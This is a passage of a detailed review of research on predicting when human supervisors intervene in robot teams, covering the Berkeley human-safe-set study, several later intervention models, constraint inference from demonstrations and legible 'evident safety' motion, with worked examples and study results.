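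A supervisor with only a stop button can't safely wait like this with Standard robots. Early turns could therefore help more in such a job than they did in the game, but this study doesn't measure that.

### Eleven people, three kinds of safe set

The fitted sets differed a good deal from person to person. When the researchers compared them for cars heading in one direction, they found three groups. Three people's sets produced arcs like those of the Standard set, three produced arcs like those of the Conservative set, and the other five produced gradual turns that began well ahead of the obstacle.

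Under the model, the three groups might be people who judged the car about right, people who wanted more clearance, and people who underrated its steering. But the estimation method is biased towards slow-turning candidates, so some of the five gradual sets could be partly an artefact of the formula.

We also don't know how stable these differences are, because the researchers fitted each person's set only once. If they had collected another 40 interventions from the same people a week later, the same three groups might have reappeared, or several people might have switched groups. McPherson concludes from the study that every user has distinct concerns. The sets do look distinct, but without a second measurement we can't tell whether the differences are lasting or arose because some people were having a good or bad day, or were still learning how the car moved.

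The average reduction of 5.2 false positives per trial was probably not spread evenly across people. For the three people whose sets resembled the Standard one, Learned robots moved much like Standard robots, so fitting a set to each of them should have changed little. If their false positives did not fall at all, the other eight people must have had about 7 fewer per trial on average. A firm could then get most of the benefit by fitting sets only for supervisors who step in early. This is a guess, because the published results give averages and not individual counts.

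Three people had sets that resembled the Conservative one, so the Learned and Conservative robots were nearly the same for them, and their answers could hardly show a preference between personal and general caution. That leaves about eight people whose answers bear on the second hypothesis, which is very few for a questionnaire.

Twelve people took part but only 11 appear in the analysis, perhaps because of the rule that excluded anyone whose fitted set was not conservative, though the group doesn't say so. A rule like this was unavoidable, because robots that followed a non-conservative set would turn too late and crash into obstacles they had detected. Outside the experiment, however, a person with such a set would still have a fleet to supervise. The obvious solution is to have their robots use the true safe set, which already makes them turn before that person would worry.

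If the rule did remove one person in 12, supervisors like this could make up from under 1% to nearly 40% of the population the participants came from. That population was also narrow, as all the participants were under 30 and had a minute's experience of driving the car. A professional who has watched the same robots for a year would probably have a more accurate idea of how they move, which would leave less for the Learned set to correct.

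### Later studies

There seems to be no published replication. Scobee and McPherson each have a dissertation chapter on the study, but both chapters report the same participants and numbers, so they add no new evidence. Other groups have since tested parts of the idea in different settings.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, had a robot learn its user's safety limits while it worked. The robot used model predictive control, which means it planned a short way ahead, carried out the first step and then planned again. When users thought the robot was becoming unsafe, they pushed it in a better direction, for example to the left. The robot ignored how hard they pushed and used only the direction to update the limits in its plan. Users taught it successfully with a few tens of corrections, in two simulated games and in a task where a real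 robot arm poured water.

Xie and colleagues call this the first method to learn safety constraints from human feedback. The Berkeley method arguably fits that description too, since an intervention is a kind of feedback, but its robots finished learning before the team task began. Learning during the task avoids the mismatch between the second and third phases of the Berkeley study, because people correct the robot in the same situation where it will use what it learns.

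The two methods also treat the timing of an intervention differently. In the Berkeley model, the supervisor intervenes at the boundary of their safe set, with some noise. Xie and colleagues assume that people usually correct a robot while it is still inside the region they consider safe, since a correction after a crash is useless. A correction then indicates the direction of the boundary but not its distance. If this assumption is more accurate, the Berkeley estimator places the boundary too far from the obstacle. That error would matter little for preventing false positives, because robots only need to turn before people act.

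Xie and colleagues also prove a limit on how many corrections the robot needs before it either learns the constraint or establishes that none of the constraints it can represent fits the user. By contrast, the Berkeley algorithm always returns the best candidate in its library, even if every candidate is poor. But Xie and colleagues studied how well one robot learns from one user, and did not measure false positives or ask anyone to supervise a team.

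Another study bears on the differences between people. In *Integrating Perceptions*, Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025) studied 61 people, mostly students, during a simulated medical evacuation with a real robot. The robot carried 31 of them as casualties, and the other 30 stood by its route as bystanders. Each person took part in six trials, in which the robot drove itself at 0.3 or 0.75 metres per second, or a hidden operator drove it at 0.5. After each trial, participants rated how safe they had felt.

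The researchers then fitted a safety score to these ratings. For a robot and a person approaching each other, the score is

S = [ (d − v²/(2A) − D_min) / (D_max − D_min) ]^ρ

with any result outside the range from 0 to 1 set to the nearest limit. Here d is the distance between them, v the speed at which they approach and A the robot's greatest braking rate. D_min and D_max are the distances at which a person next to a stationary robot is least and most safe, for example 0.46 and 3.7 metres. The first part, d − v²/(2A), is the value function for a robot braking in front of a wall. The exponent ρ is personal, and a higher ρ means that the person feels less safe at the same distance. Pandey and colleagues estimated it by maximum likelihood with normally distributed errors, much as the Berkeley group estimated its margins.

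Pandey and colleagues asked people for ratings but gave them no way to intervene, so we have to assume the score at which they would step in. Suppose it is 0.5. With a stationary robot and the distances above, the boundary is 1.3 metres from the robot for someone with a ρ of 0.5, 2.1 metres for a ρ of 1 and 2.8 metres for a ρ of 2. Differences in this one number can therefore produce quite different safe sets.

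They report that the participants' responses fell into a small number of types. This roughly agrees with the three groups in the Berkeley study, though the comparison is loose because feeling safe next to a robot is different from judging whether it will hit something else. If most people belong to one of a few types, engineers could assign a new supervisor to a type after a handful of interventions instead of fitting a set from 40.

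The ratings also depended on the person's role and changed over time. People in the casualty role felt less safe with repeated exposure to the robot, although the researchers had expected people to feel safer as they got used to it. If supervisors' judgements shift similarly, engineers will have to refit their safe sets periodically, and a set fitted to someone in one job may not suit them in another. The study doesn't show whether adapting to these differences helps, because the researchers calculated the personal values afterwards and the robot never used them.

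*Safety with Agency* (2025) reports a much larger experiment in which software supervised people, rather than people supervising robots. Eighty-three people drove in a motor-racing simulator, some with a safety filter that corrected their driving and a control group without one. One version of the filter stepped in only at the boundary of the safe set and ignored what the driver was doing. The other was designed to intervene more smoothly and leave the driver a greater sense of control. Because the roles were reversed, the experiment didn't test whether robots that respect a human safe set cause fewer false positives.

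It does show that researchers can recruit enough people to answer the question. If a study had 83 participants, the Berkeley design and the same amount of variation, a difference of about 1.7 false positives per trial would be statistically significant. The difference between the Learned and Conservative sets was 2.6, so such a study would very probably detect it if it is real.

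## How do other models predict when a person will step in?

In the Berkeley model, a supervisor intervenes when the robot looks too close to trouble, and how close is too close depends on the supervisor. Other researchers treat an intervention as, for example, a judgement of how the robot is behaving or the result of weighing downsides. Most of them modelled interventions only to train robots, but their models also imply when people will step in, and these predictions often differ from the Berkeley model's.

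### A permitted set based on the robot's doubt

In the same year as the Berkeley study, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) reached almost the same definition in *HG-DAgger* while working on imitation learning, in which a robot learns a task by copying an expert. A partly trained car drives until the expert thinks it has entered an unsafe region. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control, and the car trains on what the expert did while in control. Kelly and colleagues call the states that the expert judges safe the permitted set, their equivalent of the human safe set, and assume that the expert takes over whenever the car leaves it.

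They estimate the set very differently, though. The car's policy (the rule that chooses its actions) consists of several neural networks trained on the same data. If the networks disagree about what to do, the training data probably contains few similar situations. Kelly and colleagues call the amount of disagreement "doubt". They record it at every takeover and average the last quarter of the records, because the policy is closer to its final form by then. The estimated permitted set contains every state where the doubt is no higher than this average.

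The Berkeley estimate of the margin μ is also an average over interventions, but it averages how close the supervisor expects the robot to come to an obstacle, whereas doubt measures how unfamiliar the situation is to the robot. Calculating doubt requires no equations of motion, so the method could work for robots that are too complicated for a reachability calculation.

In simulation, the car had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. With the finished policy, it collided 0.6 times and left the road 0.6 times per kilometre when it started inside the estimated set. When it started outside, these figures rose to 7.5 and 12.1. The threshold therefore separates situations this car can handle from ones it can't.

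This doesn't show whether the threshold predicts when the expert will step in, because the experiment measured where the car failed. The expert also can't see the networks' disagreement. If all the networks agree on a bad action, doubt is low even though the expert is alarmed. An odd-looking but harmless stretch of road can raise doubt without worrying the expert.

### Leaving a robot alone as evidence

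HG-DAgger trains only on the stretches where the expert has control, and the Berkeley estimator uses only the states where the supervisor intervened. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) argue in *MILE* that this wastes information. If someone watches a household robot load a dishwasher and doesn't interfere, the robot's actions are presumably good enough.

In their model, people compare what they would do themselves with what they expect the robot to do, and step in if the difference is worth the effort. The probability of an intervention in state s is

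P(intervene) = Φ( Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c )

Here Q measures how well things turn out after an action, a_h is what the person would do, and a_r is what the robot might do. E averages over the actions the person expects from the robot, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. The person decides before seeing the robot's next action, so the decision depends more on what they expect the robot to do than on what it was about to do.

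Korkmaz and Bıyık illustrate this with a robot moving quickly towards a jar on the edge of a worktop. Suppose the person thinks there is an even chance that the robot will knock the jar off, and that the effort of stepping in is 1. If the jar is glass and its loss counts as 3, the expected gain from stepping in is 1.5 and the probability of an intervention is Φ(0.5), or 69%. If the jar is plastic and its loss counts as 1, the probability is 31%.

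Suppose the person leaves the robot alone near the glass jar. Under the model, the chance of this was only 31%. It would have been 76% if the person had thought the robot had a one in ten chance of hitting the jar. One such observation therefore favours the lower estimate of the risk by about 2.5 to 1, and five independent observations favour it by about 90 to 1.

These odds assume that the person was watching. Someone who supervises six robots leaves five of them alone at any moment, mostly because they are looking at the sixth. An estimator that counted this as approval would overestimate how relaxed the person is. The Berkeley estimator avoids this by ignoring uneventful moments. Engineers would need to know where the supervisor was looking to use those moments safely with a team.

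Korkmaz and Bıyık train one neural network to represent the person's preferred actions and another to represent what the person expects of the robot. The training uses every time step, whether or not the person intervened. Spencer and colleagues' 2020 method also learned from periods without intervention. Korkmaz and Bıyık say it learned a cost for each action and constrained the costs of actions that the person allowed, but didn't model why the person chose not to intervene.

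In a study with ten people, a real robot arm had to put an octagonal block through the matching hole in a box, and participants could take over with a game controller. They intervened about 30–40% of the time. Korkmaz and Bıyık's model predicted these interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no intervention, which would be right 60–70% of the time. They say they know of no earlier computational model of when interventions occur in human-robot teams, but the Berkeley model is one, and they didn't test theirs against it.

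The study also provides little evidence about effort. The researchers set c by hand for each task, and in their simulations they tuned it to keep interventions below 30%. Nobody has yet checked whether harder-to-use controls reduce interventions by roughly the amount the formula predicts.

The person's expectations are also likely to change as the robot learns. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that someone who has shown a robot how to handle a situation may assume that it won't make the same mistake again. If the robot repeats the mistake, the person may stop expecting it to learn and may step in sooner next time. A supervisor's safe set has no variable for these changes in expectations.

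### Stalled progress

MILE and the Berkeley model predict interventions from the present state alone. Korkmaz and Bıyık list this as a limitation, because people sometimes wait to see whether a robot recovers. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found evidence that recent history affects when people step in. They recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm as it learned three handling tasks over about 2,000 attempts.

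For each task, the researchers trained a reference policy and used it to calculate V*, which is higher the sooner a skilled robot could finish from the present state. Unlike the safety value V, V* measures progress towards a goal. People tended to take over after V* had recently stopped rising or had fallen. Earlier models assumed that people take over in response to a poor action, but the quality of the robot's current action, compared with the best available one, was almost the same at takeovers as at other times.

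Their model therefore compares V* now with V* k steps ago. If the gain is below a threshold δ, the person intervenes with a high probability, and otherwise with a low one. The researchers used a single k and δ for all participants and tasks, and tested the model on data they had held back:

| Model | Predicted interventions that happened | Actual interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the observed rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
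| Poor current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Of the predictors compared, stalled progress is the best, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicts don't happen, and it misses about two in five of those that do. The comparison also left out MILE, which considers the person's expectations and effort as well as the quality of the action.

The set-up may also have favoured the result. Teegavarapu and colleagues report that participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If participants were instructed to do this, the finding partly reflects those instructions. The arm was also moving objects on a simulated table, so nobody had to prevent a crash.

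The same data support the Berkeley group's choice to have its estimator ignore how people steer after stepping in, because people's corrections were often poor. On average, the corrective actions implied 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best action, compared with 1.91 times for full demonstrations, and 30% of the intervention segments moved the robot further from its goal.

### Weighing the costs of taking over

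*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) presents Flip-Team, a framework that calculates when a person and an autonomous controller *should* exchange control, assuming that both act to minimize total cost. The framework predicts real interventions only if people behave roughly that way.

Taking over has a cost h for the person, mainly from the effort of switching attention. The controller incurs a cost a when it requests a handover. Let Δ be the future cost the team avoids if the person is in control instead of the controller. While the controller is in charge, the person can try to override it without its agreement, but the override happens only with probability p. Banik and Hovakimyan call p the override propensity. It summarises how trust, workload and other factors affect the person's likelihood of following through, without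 modelling them separately.

Compared with leaving the robot alone, the expected change in cost is

- h − pΔ for an override
- h + a − Δ for an agreed handover

An override beats leaving the robot alone if Δ is greater than h/p, and beats a handover if Δ is less than a/(1 − p). Both conditions can hold only if h/p is no greater than a/(1 − p), which simplifies to

p ≥ h/(h + a)

Below this threshold, an override is never the cheapest choice. (The costs in Flip-Team grow with the robot's deviation from its target. The threshold takes this simple form when h and a grow in the same way, and otherwise varies with the state.)

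In the test, h was 0.3 and a was 0.2, so the threshold was 0.6. Under Banik and Hovakimyan's cost function, overriding is the best option at a p of 0.7 when the saving Δ is between 0.43 and 0.67. At a p of 0.3, it is never the best option, and the team should leave the robot alone until the saving reaches 0.5, then agree on a handover. Their published switching rule differs slightly from this, because at a p of 0.3 it has the team hand over once the saving passes 0.29.

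Flip-Team was tested on a simulated quadrotor that had to descend to a set altitude in 30 steps. A faster but more costly controller stood in for the person. Over 1,000 runs, Flip-Team's average cost was 40.5, which was 6% lower than when the simulated person always had control (43.2) and 11% lower than when the autonomous controller always did (45.6). (The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which its results table doesn't support.) Handing control to the simulated person whenever the error exceeded a fixed limit had the highest average cost, 55.3. A supervisor with a fixed boundary follows a similar rule, so such a supervisor may be predictable but inefficient.

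The researchers chose the values of p themselves, using 0.3 at the start of the descent, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 at the end. They report that the simulated person kept trying to override early in the descent, although p was then below the threshold at which an override could be worthwhile. They leave calibration on real operators to future work.

For real use, they suggest looking at the occasions when the controller hadn't asked for a handover, and estimating p as the share in which the person overrode it anyway. But this share depends on how well the robot behaves. If the robot never makes a mistake, its supervisor has no reason to override it, so the estimate would be zero and Flip-Team would recommend alerting the supervisor. To measure a person's readiness to intervene, engineers would have to count only the occasions when an override was worthwhile.

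### Corrections that change the robot's objective

A person who can touch the robot can show what they want as well as that something is wrong. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* describes a typical case in which someone sees a robot arm making a mistake and guides it back by hand. In 2018, Bajcsy and colleagues treated such pushes as information about the robot's objective, meaning how much weight it should give to things like speed and clearance. Their method changes the weight of one feature at a time, which makes sense because people's pushes are imprecise. Someone who pushes an arm away from a laptop may also lower it by accident, and a robot that learned from every aspect of the push would also learn to stay low.

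Under this model, interventions should become rarer as the robot's objective approaches the person's. In the Berkeley model, a supervisor keeps intervening at the same boundary as long as robots keep crossing it. An adapted robot may behave similarly under both models, since it turns earlier whether it gives clearance more weight or avoids the edge of a safe set.

The two models differ more when the robot's sensors fail. Suppose a robot hasn't detected a bollard and the supervisor pushes the robot aside. Its objective is correct, but if it tries to explain the push using only what it has detected, it may conclude that the supervisor prefers longer routes or dislikes that part of the car park. In the Berkeley model, an alarm from a supervisor whose robots keep to their safe set is evidence that the robot missed something. The robot should check whether a missed obstacle would explain the push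 before changing its objective.

### Learning limits from safe behaviour

Interventions reveal a supervisor's limits only when something already looks wrong, so Scobee turned to safe demonstrations. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which he wrote with Sastry, describes a method that uses the attractive options people don't take to infer what they regard as forbidden.

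The method assumes that people mostly choose efficient routes, with some randomness. Suppose there are three ways across a room, and without restrictions 60% of people would walk straight through the middle, 20% would go round on the left and 20% on the right. We watch five people, and all of them go left. If the middle is forbidden, the probability of going left rises from 20% to 50%, so the five walks become 2.5⁵, or about 98, times as likely. If only the right is forbidden, that probability rises to 25%, and the walks become about three times as likely. The method therefore infers that the middle is forbidden, because it is more surprising that nobody used the middle than that nobody went right.

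If a constraint rules out a share m of the expected routes but none of the observed ones, it makes N demonstrations (1/(1 − m))^N times as likely. The algorithm adds the most informative constraint, recalculates which routes people would take, and repeats. Without a stopping rule, it would eventually forbid almost everything that nobody happened to do. Scobee and Sastry stop when another constraint would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. With their threshold, a new constraint has to rule out at least 9.5% of the routes still expected.

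This rule doesn't always prevent mistakes. Once the middle is forbidden, half of the remaining routes in the example go right. The algorithm would forbid those too, even if all five people went left out of habit. More demonstrations would help if some people went right.

Scobee and Sastry tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and used walks without the obstacle to learn how people value short routes. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle but missed some of its squares and wrongly marked three others.

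The method requires every demonstration to respect the constraint. If one of the 16 volunteers had stepped on the obstacle, the algorithm could not have marked that square as forbidden. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) relaxes a different requirement, that people know exactly where each action will take them. It allows for a person who accepts some risk of entering a forbidden state, and estimates that tolerance as the highest risk the person took in any demonstration.

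In their simulation, each move on a grid had a 10% chance of slipping in one of the seven other directions. Someone who walks past a forbidden square therefore accepts a 1.4% chance of slipping into it, and someone who walks straight at it has a 90% chance of entering. If we only see them walk past, their tolerance could be anywhere between these two figures. The estimate would be 1.4%, which is cautious but may be far too low. The test didn't show how well the method measures tolerance, because the researchers fixed tolerance at 25% for both the true and the candidate constraints. They used 100 simulated trips and no human data.

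*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on Scobee and Sastry's formulation. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) applies the method to systems that move continuously by approximating them with a table of states, and tests this on a pendulum. This matters for robots because their position and speed vary continuously. But Qadri and colleagues showed that a constraint learned this way may include states where a crash hasn't happened yet but is unavoidable, and so may depend on the demonstrator's vehicle.

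Demonstrations are also a problem for predicting supervisors because the method learns from what people choose to do, and a supervisor doesn't choose the robots' routes. If no robot ever drives through a narrow gap, that may reflect how the route planner works more than what the supervisor prefers. Engineers would have to ask supervisors to drive the robot themselves, as the Berkeley participants did for a minute. Even then, people may accept a narrow gap when they are steering but dislike it when they are only watching.

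### One robot, several predictions

In the earlier example, the supervisor stops a robot that is 4.5 metres from a wall and moving at 4 metres per second, although it needs only 2 metres to stop. Most of the models can explain this one intervention. The supervisor may underestimate the brakes, or they may expect the robot to carry on and think that stopping it is worth the effort. Perhaps they would never drive that fast so close to a wall themselves.

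The progress model has more trouble predicting when the supervisor will step in, because V* assumes that the robot behaves as well as possible from now on. If the robot's goal lies beyond the wall, V* falls sharply only at 2 metres from the wall, when a crash becomes unavoidable. The model would therefore predict that most interventions come too late to prevent a crash. With a value function based on the supervisor's own beliefs, the drop would come at 4 metres, which is still later than this supervisor acts.

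If we change the situation, the models' predictions differ more clearly:

| Model | Stopping the robot takes more effort | The robot waits 3 m from the wall, its job unfinished | The robot has never seen such a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's safe set | No change | No intervention | No change |
| Doubt threshold (HG-DAgger) | No change | Only if doubt is high | Earlier intervention |
| Expected gain (MILE) | Fewer interventions | Only if acting is worth the effort | Earlier if the person expects it to fail |
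| Stalled progress | No change | Likely intervention | No change |
| Switching costs (Flip-Team) | Fewer interventions | Only if the saving exceeds the cost | Only if the robot will perform worse |
| Constraints from demonstrations | No change | No intervention | No change |

Engineers could refit some of these models after each change. For instance, if people waited longer because the button was stiff, refitting the Berkeley estimator would give a smaller margin, but the estimator could not have predicted the change.

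Varying the robots' speed or the supervisor's recent experience could also test the models against each other. The Berkeley model predicts that the supervisor will let slower robots come closer to the wall, by an amount that depends on what the supervisor believes about the brakes. The doubt threshold predicts a change only if the networks disagree more at one speed than at another. If the last ten robots all braked in time, a person in the MILE model expects the next one to brake too and is less likely to step in, whereas a fixed safe set predicts no change.

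To compare the models fairly, researchers would need to record each approach in full, including those nobody interrupts, and where the supervisor was looking. Each participant would also need to drive the robot first, so that the constraint method has demonstrations to learn from. Researchers could then vary speed, effort and waiting in random order, fit every model to half of each person's data and see which best predicts the other half. The instructions should not mention danger or progress, since either could suggest a reason to step in.

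The existing experiments can't show which kind of model predicts interventions better, because each gave people mainly one kind of reason to intervene. In the Berkeley study every intervention was meant to prevent a crash, while the arm in the *Q-OIL* study could get stuck but had nothing dangerous to hit. A warehouse supervisor sees both kinds of problem, and may well stop one robot because it is too close to a shelf and take over another because it has stood still for a minute. If so, the best predictor would combine a safe set with a measure of progress, and fitting the two parts separately would require recordings with enough of both kinds of intervention.

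## Can a robot show that it is safe before the supervisor has to decide?

McPherson thinks the adapted robots in the Berkeley study still caused some false positives because they did not turn until they reached the boundary. In the later chapters of his dissertation, he tries to give the supervisor evidence sooner by choosing motion that a robot would be unlikely to make if it had not detected the obstacle.

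In the wall example, robots could show that they have detected the wall by braking early. At 4 metres per second, the supervisor who underrates the brakes steps in 4.5 metres from the wall. Suppose robots that have detected the wall start braking gently, at 1 metre per second squared, from 8 metres away. By 4.5 metres they have slowed to 3 metres per second, and at that speed this supervisor wouldn't step in until 2.75 metres. A robot still at full speed at 4.5 metres has probably failed to detect the wall. Braking gently adds an eighth of a second over that stretch, but the robot has to detect the wall from almost twice as far away.

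### Predictable and legible motion

McPherson builds on work about robot arms that reach for objects. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, call motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) had already found, in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, that the two can conflict. Suppose two bottles stand side by side and the robot is reaching for the one on the right. A straight reach is predictable, but for most of the way the observer can't tell which bottle the robot is reaching for. A reach that swings out to the right at once is less direct, but it soon lets the observer rule out the bottle on the left.

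In their model, the observer expects the robot to keep some cost low, such as the length of its path. Having watched it move from the start S to a point Q, the observer asks how much of a detour this would be on the way to each goal G:

P(G | path so far) ∝ exp( −[ cost so far + K_G(Q) − K_G(S) ] )

Here K_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given point, and the observer considers all goals equally likely at the start.

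Suppose the two targets are 4 metres ahead of the robot, one 1 metre to the left and the other 1 metre to the right. The robot moves forward at 1 metre per second, and each metre of path carries a penalty of 5. After one second on the straight path to the right-hand target, the robot is 3.09 metres from that target and 3.25 metres from the other, and the observer gives the right-hand target a probability of 69%. If the robot had swung 0.75 metres to the right in that second, the distances would be 3.01 and 3.47 metres and the probability would be 91%. On the straight path, the probability takes about two seconds to reach that level.

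Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction between legible and predictable paths on 432 people online, who watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and earned more points the earlier they answered correctly. They averaged 6.75 points on legible paths and 5.73 on predictable ones, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores.

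Other participants rated how well each path matched their expectations. They rated the predictable path higher for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, they got five different answers. One person thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. Supervisors who are new to a robot may also have different expectations of how it normally moves, which would make it harder to design a movement that they will all notice is unusual.

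Exaggerating a path also helps only up to a point. In a further experiment with 297 usable responses, legibility rose as the paths became less direct and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more likely to think the robot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how indirect a legible path may be. A supervisor who thinks a robot has no particular goal may well stop it.

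### The supervisor as a tester of hypotheses

A supervisor usually cares less about where a robot is going than about whether it has detected an obstacle. McPherson extends legibility to such questions by treating the observer as testing two hypotheses. The default, H₀, could be that the robot is unaware of the obstacle, and the alternative, H₁, that the robot is avoiding it. Each hypothesis has its own cost function, J₀ or J₁, which the robot would be trying to minimise if that hypothesis were true.

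The observer compares how likely the robot's controls u are under each hypothesis:

Λ(u) = P(u | H₀) / P(u | H₁)

The observer rejects the default if Λ is at or below a threshold η, so an informative robot should make Λ as small as possible.

McPherson calculates the probabilities with the Boltzmann distribution, P(u | Hᵢ) = exp(−Jᵢ(u))/Zᵢ. The constant Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it requires summing exp(−Jᵢ(u)) over every way the controls could vary in time. Dragan and Srinivasa approximated Zᵢ from the lowest cost of reaching each goal. That cost has a simple formula for an arm that can move in any direction, but generally not for a car with limited steering. An earlier attempt to apply their method to a car was too slow to run while driving.

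McPherson's solution is to notice that the constants don't depend on what the robot does. Taking the logarithm gives

log Λ(u) = J₁(u) − J₀(u) + log(Z₁/Z₀)

and the last term is the same for every motion. The robot can ignore it and minimise J₁(u) − J₀(u). To show that it is doing one task and not another, in other words, it should do well at the first and badly at the second. If any motion at all would persuade the observer, this one will, because no other motion has a lower Λ. That guarantee assumes that the observer judges the robot by the same two costs, and it leaves out any beliefs they held beforehand.

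This also helps to settle a disagreement over whether legibility and predictability conflict. A predictable motion has a low J₁, while a legible one has a low J₁ and a high J₀. Motions often have both properties because both require a low J₁, but a motion can be predictable without being legible if its J₀ is also low.

Each step of the optimisation takes no more computation than the two ordinary tasks combined, but this doesn't guarantee that a best answer exists, as McPherson's example shows.

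### Two targets

In that example, a robot reaches for the target g₁ on the right and wants to rule out the target g₀ on the left. Each hypothesis has the cost

Jᵢ = |x(T) − gᵢ|² + ∫ |u|² dt

which is the squared distance from the target at the end plus the effort of getting there. When we subtract one cost from the other, the effort cancels. What remains gets smaller without limit as the robot moves further to the right, so the most informative motion would sail past the target and never stop.

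McPherson's method includes a weight α on the real task, which prevents this:

minimise (1 + α) J₁(u) − J₀(u)

If effort has little weight, the robot now heads for the point g₁ + (g₁ − g₀)/α. With the targets 1 metre to either side, the robot heads for a point 3 metres to the right if α is 1, and 1.5 metres to the right if α is 4. If α is very large, it heads almost exactly for the target g₁.

The robot can change α as it moves because it keeps replanning (receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control). McPherson starts with a low α so that the robot communicates early, then raises it with each new plan so that the robot still arrives. The table shows this method for the targets above, with a new plan every second and illustrative values of α.

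| Second | α | Point the robot heads for (m right) | Position at the end of the second (m right) | Position on the straight path (m right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Very large | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ordinary robot takes three seconds to get as far to the right as the informative robot gets in the first second. In McPherson's own plot, the ordinary robot also takes three times as long to move two units to the right. But the informative robot's path is about 4% longer in the table.

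With five targets in a row, the robot has less freedom. McPherson's paths to the outermost two swing wide, but on the way to a target in the middle, any large swing would suggest that the robot was heading for a neighbouring target. For a middle target, the robot makes a sharp early sidestep until it is in line with the target, then drives straight at it.

### Evident safety

McPherson then applies the same objective to the Dubins car. Under H₀, the car should finish near its goal without much steering. Under H₁, it should also stay away from a particular place. In his plots, the best path under H₁ keeps further from that place than the best path under H₀, but the two look so alike that a supervisor could easily mistake one for the other. The informative path veers off early enough to make the avoidance obvious, which he calls evident safety.

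The algebra is simple here. The cost under H₁ is J₀ minus a·∫r² dt, where r is the distance from the place to avoid and a is a weight. Putting this into the weighted objective and dividing by α gives

J₀ − (1 + 1/α) · a · ∫ r² dt

This is the cost function of an ordinary car avoiding an obstacle, but with a larger weight on distance. The weight is twice as large when α is 1 and five times as large when α is 0.25. In this example, a robot shows that it is safe by acting as if its weight on distance from the obstacle were several times larger than it is. This resembles the Conservative set, which did well in the Berkeley study, but here the extra caution comes early and can fade as α rises.

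The cost that McPherson chose rewards the square of the distance, so moving from 10 to 11 metres away counts for seven times as much as moving from 1 to 2. A reward that faded with distance would fit real obstacles better.

A more serious gap is that the method can't yet handle hard limits, such as a human safe set. A state forbidden under H₁ has infinite cost, and McPherson says it is still unclear how to subtract two costs when they allow different states. He suggests replacing forbidden regions with a cost that repels the robot from them. One could then build that cost from a supervisor's fitted value function, but he doesn't try this.

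McPherson also didn't test any of this on people. His evidence for evident safety is a set of computed paths, and no supervisor has judged whether they are reassuring. He doubts that people compare hypotheses as thoroughly as his model does, and thinks that risk aversion may skew their decisions when safety is at stake.

### Does legible motion change when people step in?

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm as it tried 64 times to put a coloured shape into the matching hole. They could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they thought it was going wrong. For half of them, the robot would have succeeded unaided on 75% of the attempts, and for the other half on 25%. Within each half, some people saw direct paths, some saw legible paths and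 others saw paths designed to disguise the target.

Legibility did not significantly affect how often people corrected a robot that would have succeeded, or how often they failed to correct one that was about to fail. The robot's competence affected both. People needlessly corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's good attempts and 2.0% of the incompetent robot's. They missed 2.8% of the competent robot's failures and 11.3% of the incompetent robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. This is hard to reconcile with any model in which a good record makes people less likely to step in.

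The result suggests that legible motion won't by itself prevent false positives, but it isn't decisive. Only 20 people saw each kind of path, and the task didn't reward them for deciding early. With direct and legible paths, they made their corrections when the arm had on average only 4% to 16% of its path left, and by then even a direct path has usually made the target clear. Early evidence would be more useful to a supervisor who has half a second to stop a robot and five others to watch.

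People did act on legible motion when it could save them effort. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that guess what a user is reaching for and help steer towards it. In a simulation with 20 people and two targets close together, the researchers paused each attempt halfway and asked whether the robot had understood. Participants said yes 38% of the time with direct assistance, 96% with moderately legible assistance and 99% with the strongest version, although some found that version too assertive. On a real arm, 15 people gave 27% less steering input when the assistance was legible, but the task took 12% longer.

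What the motion communicates also matters. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk up and down a 2-metre-wide corridor while a robot came the other way. A robot that signalled its destination got the lowest ratings for competence, 4.6 out of 9. Two versions that signalled which side they would pass on, and adapted to the person, scored 5.7 and 5.8. People also walked more smoothly with robots that signalled a side. Anyone in a corridor can already see where the robot is going, but they need to know how to get past it. In another study with 45 people, legible motion still helped them walk smoothly when they were distracted, though their ratings didn't consistently reflect this. This is encouraging for supervisors, because their attention is nearly always divided.

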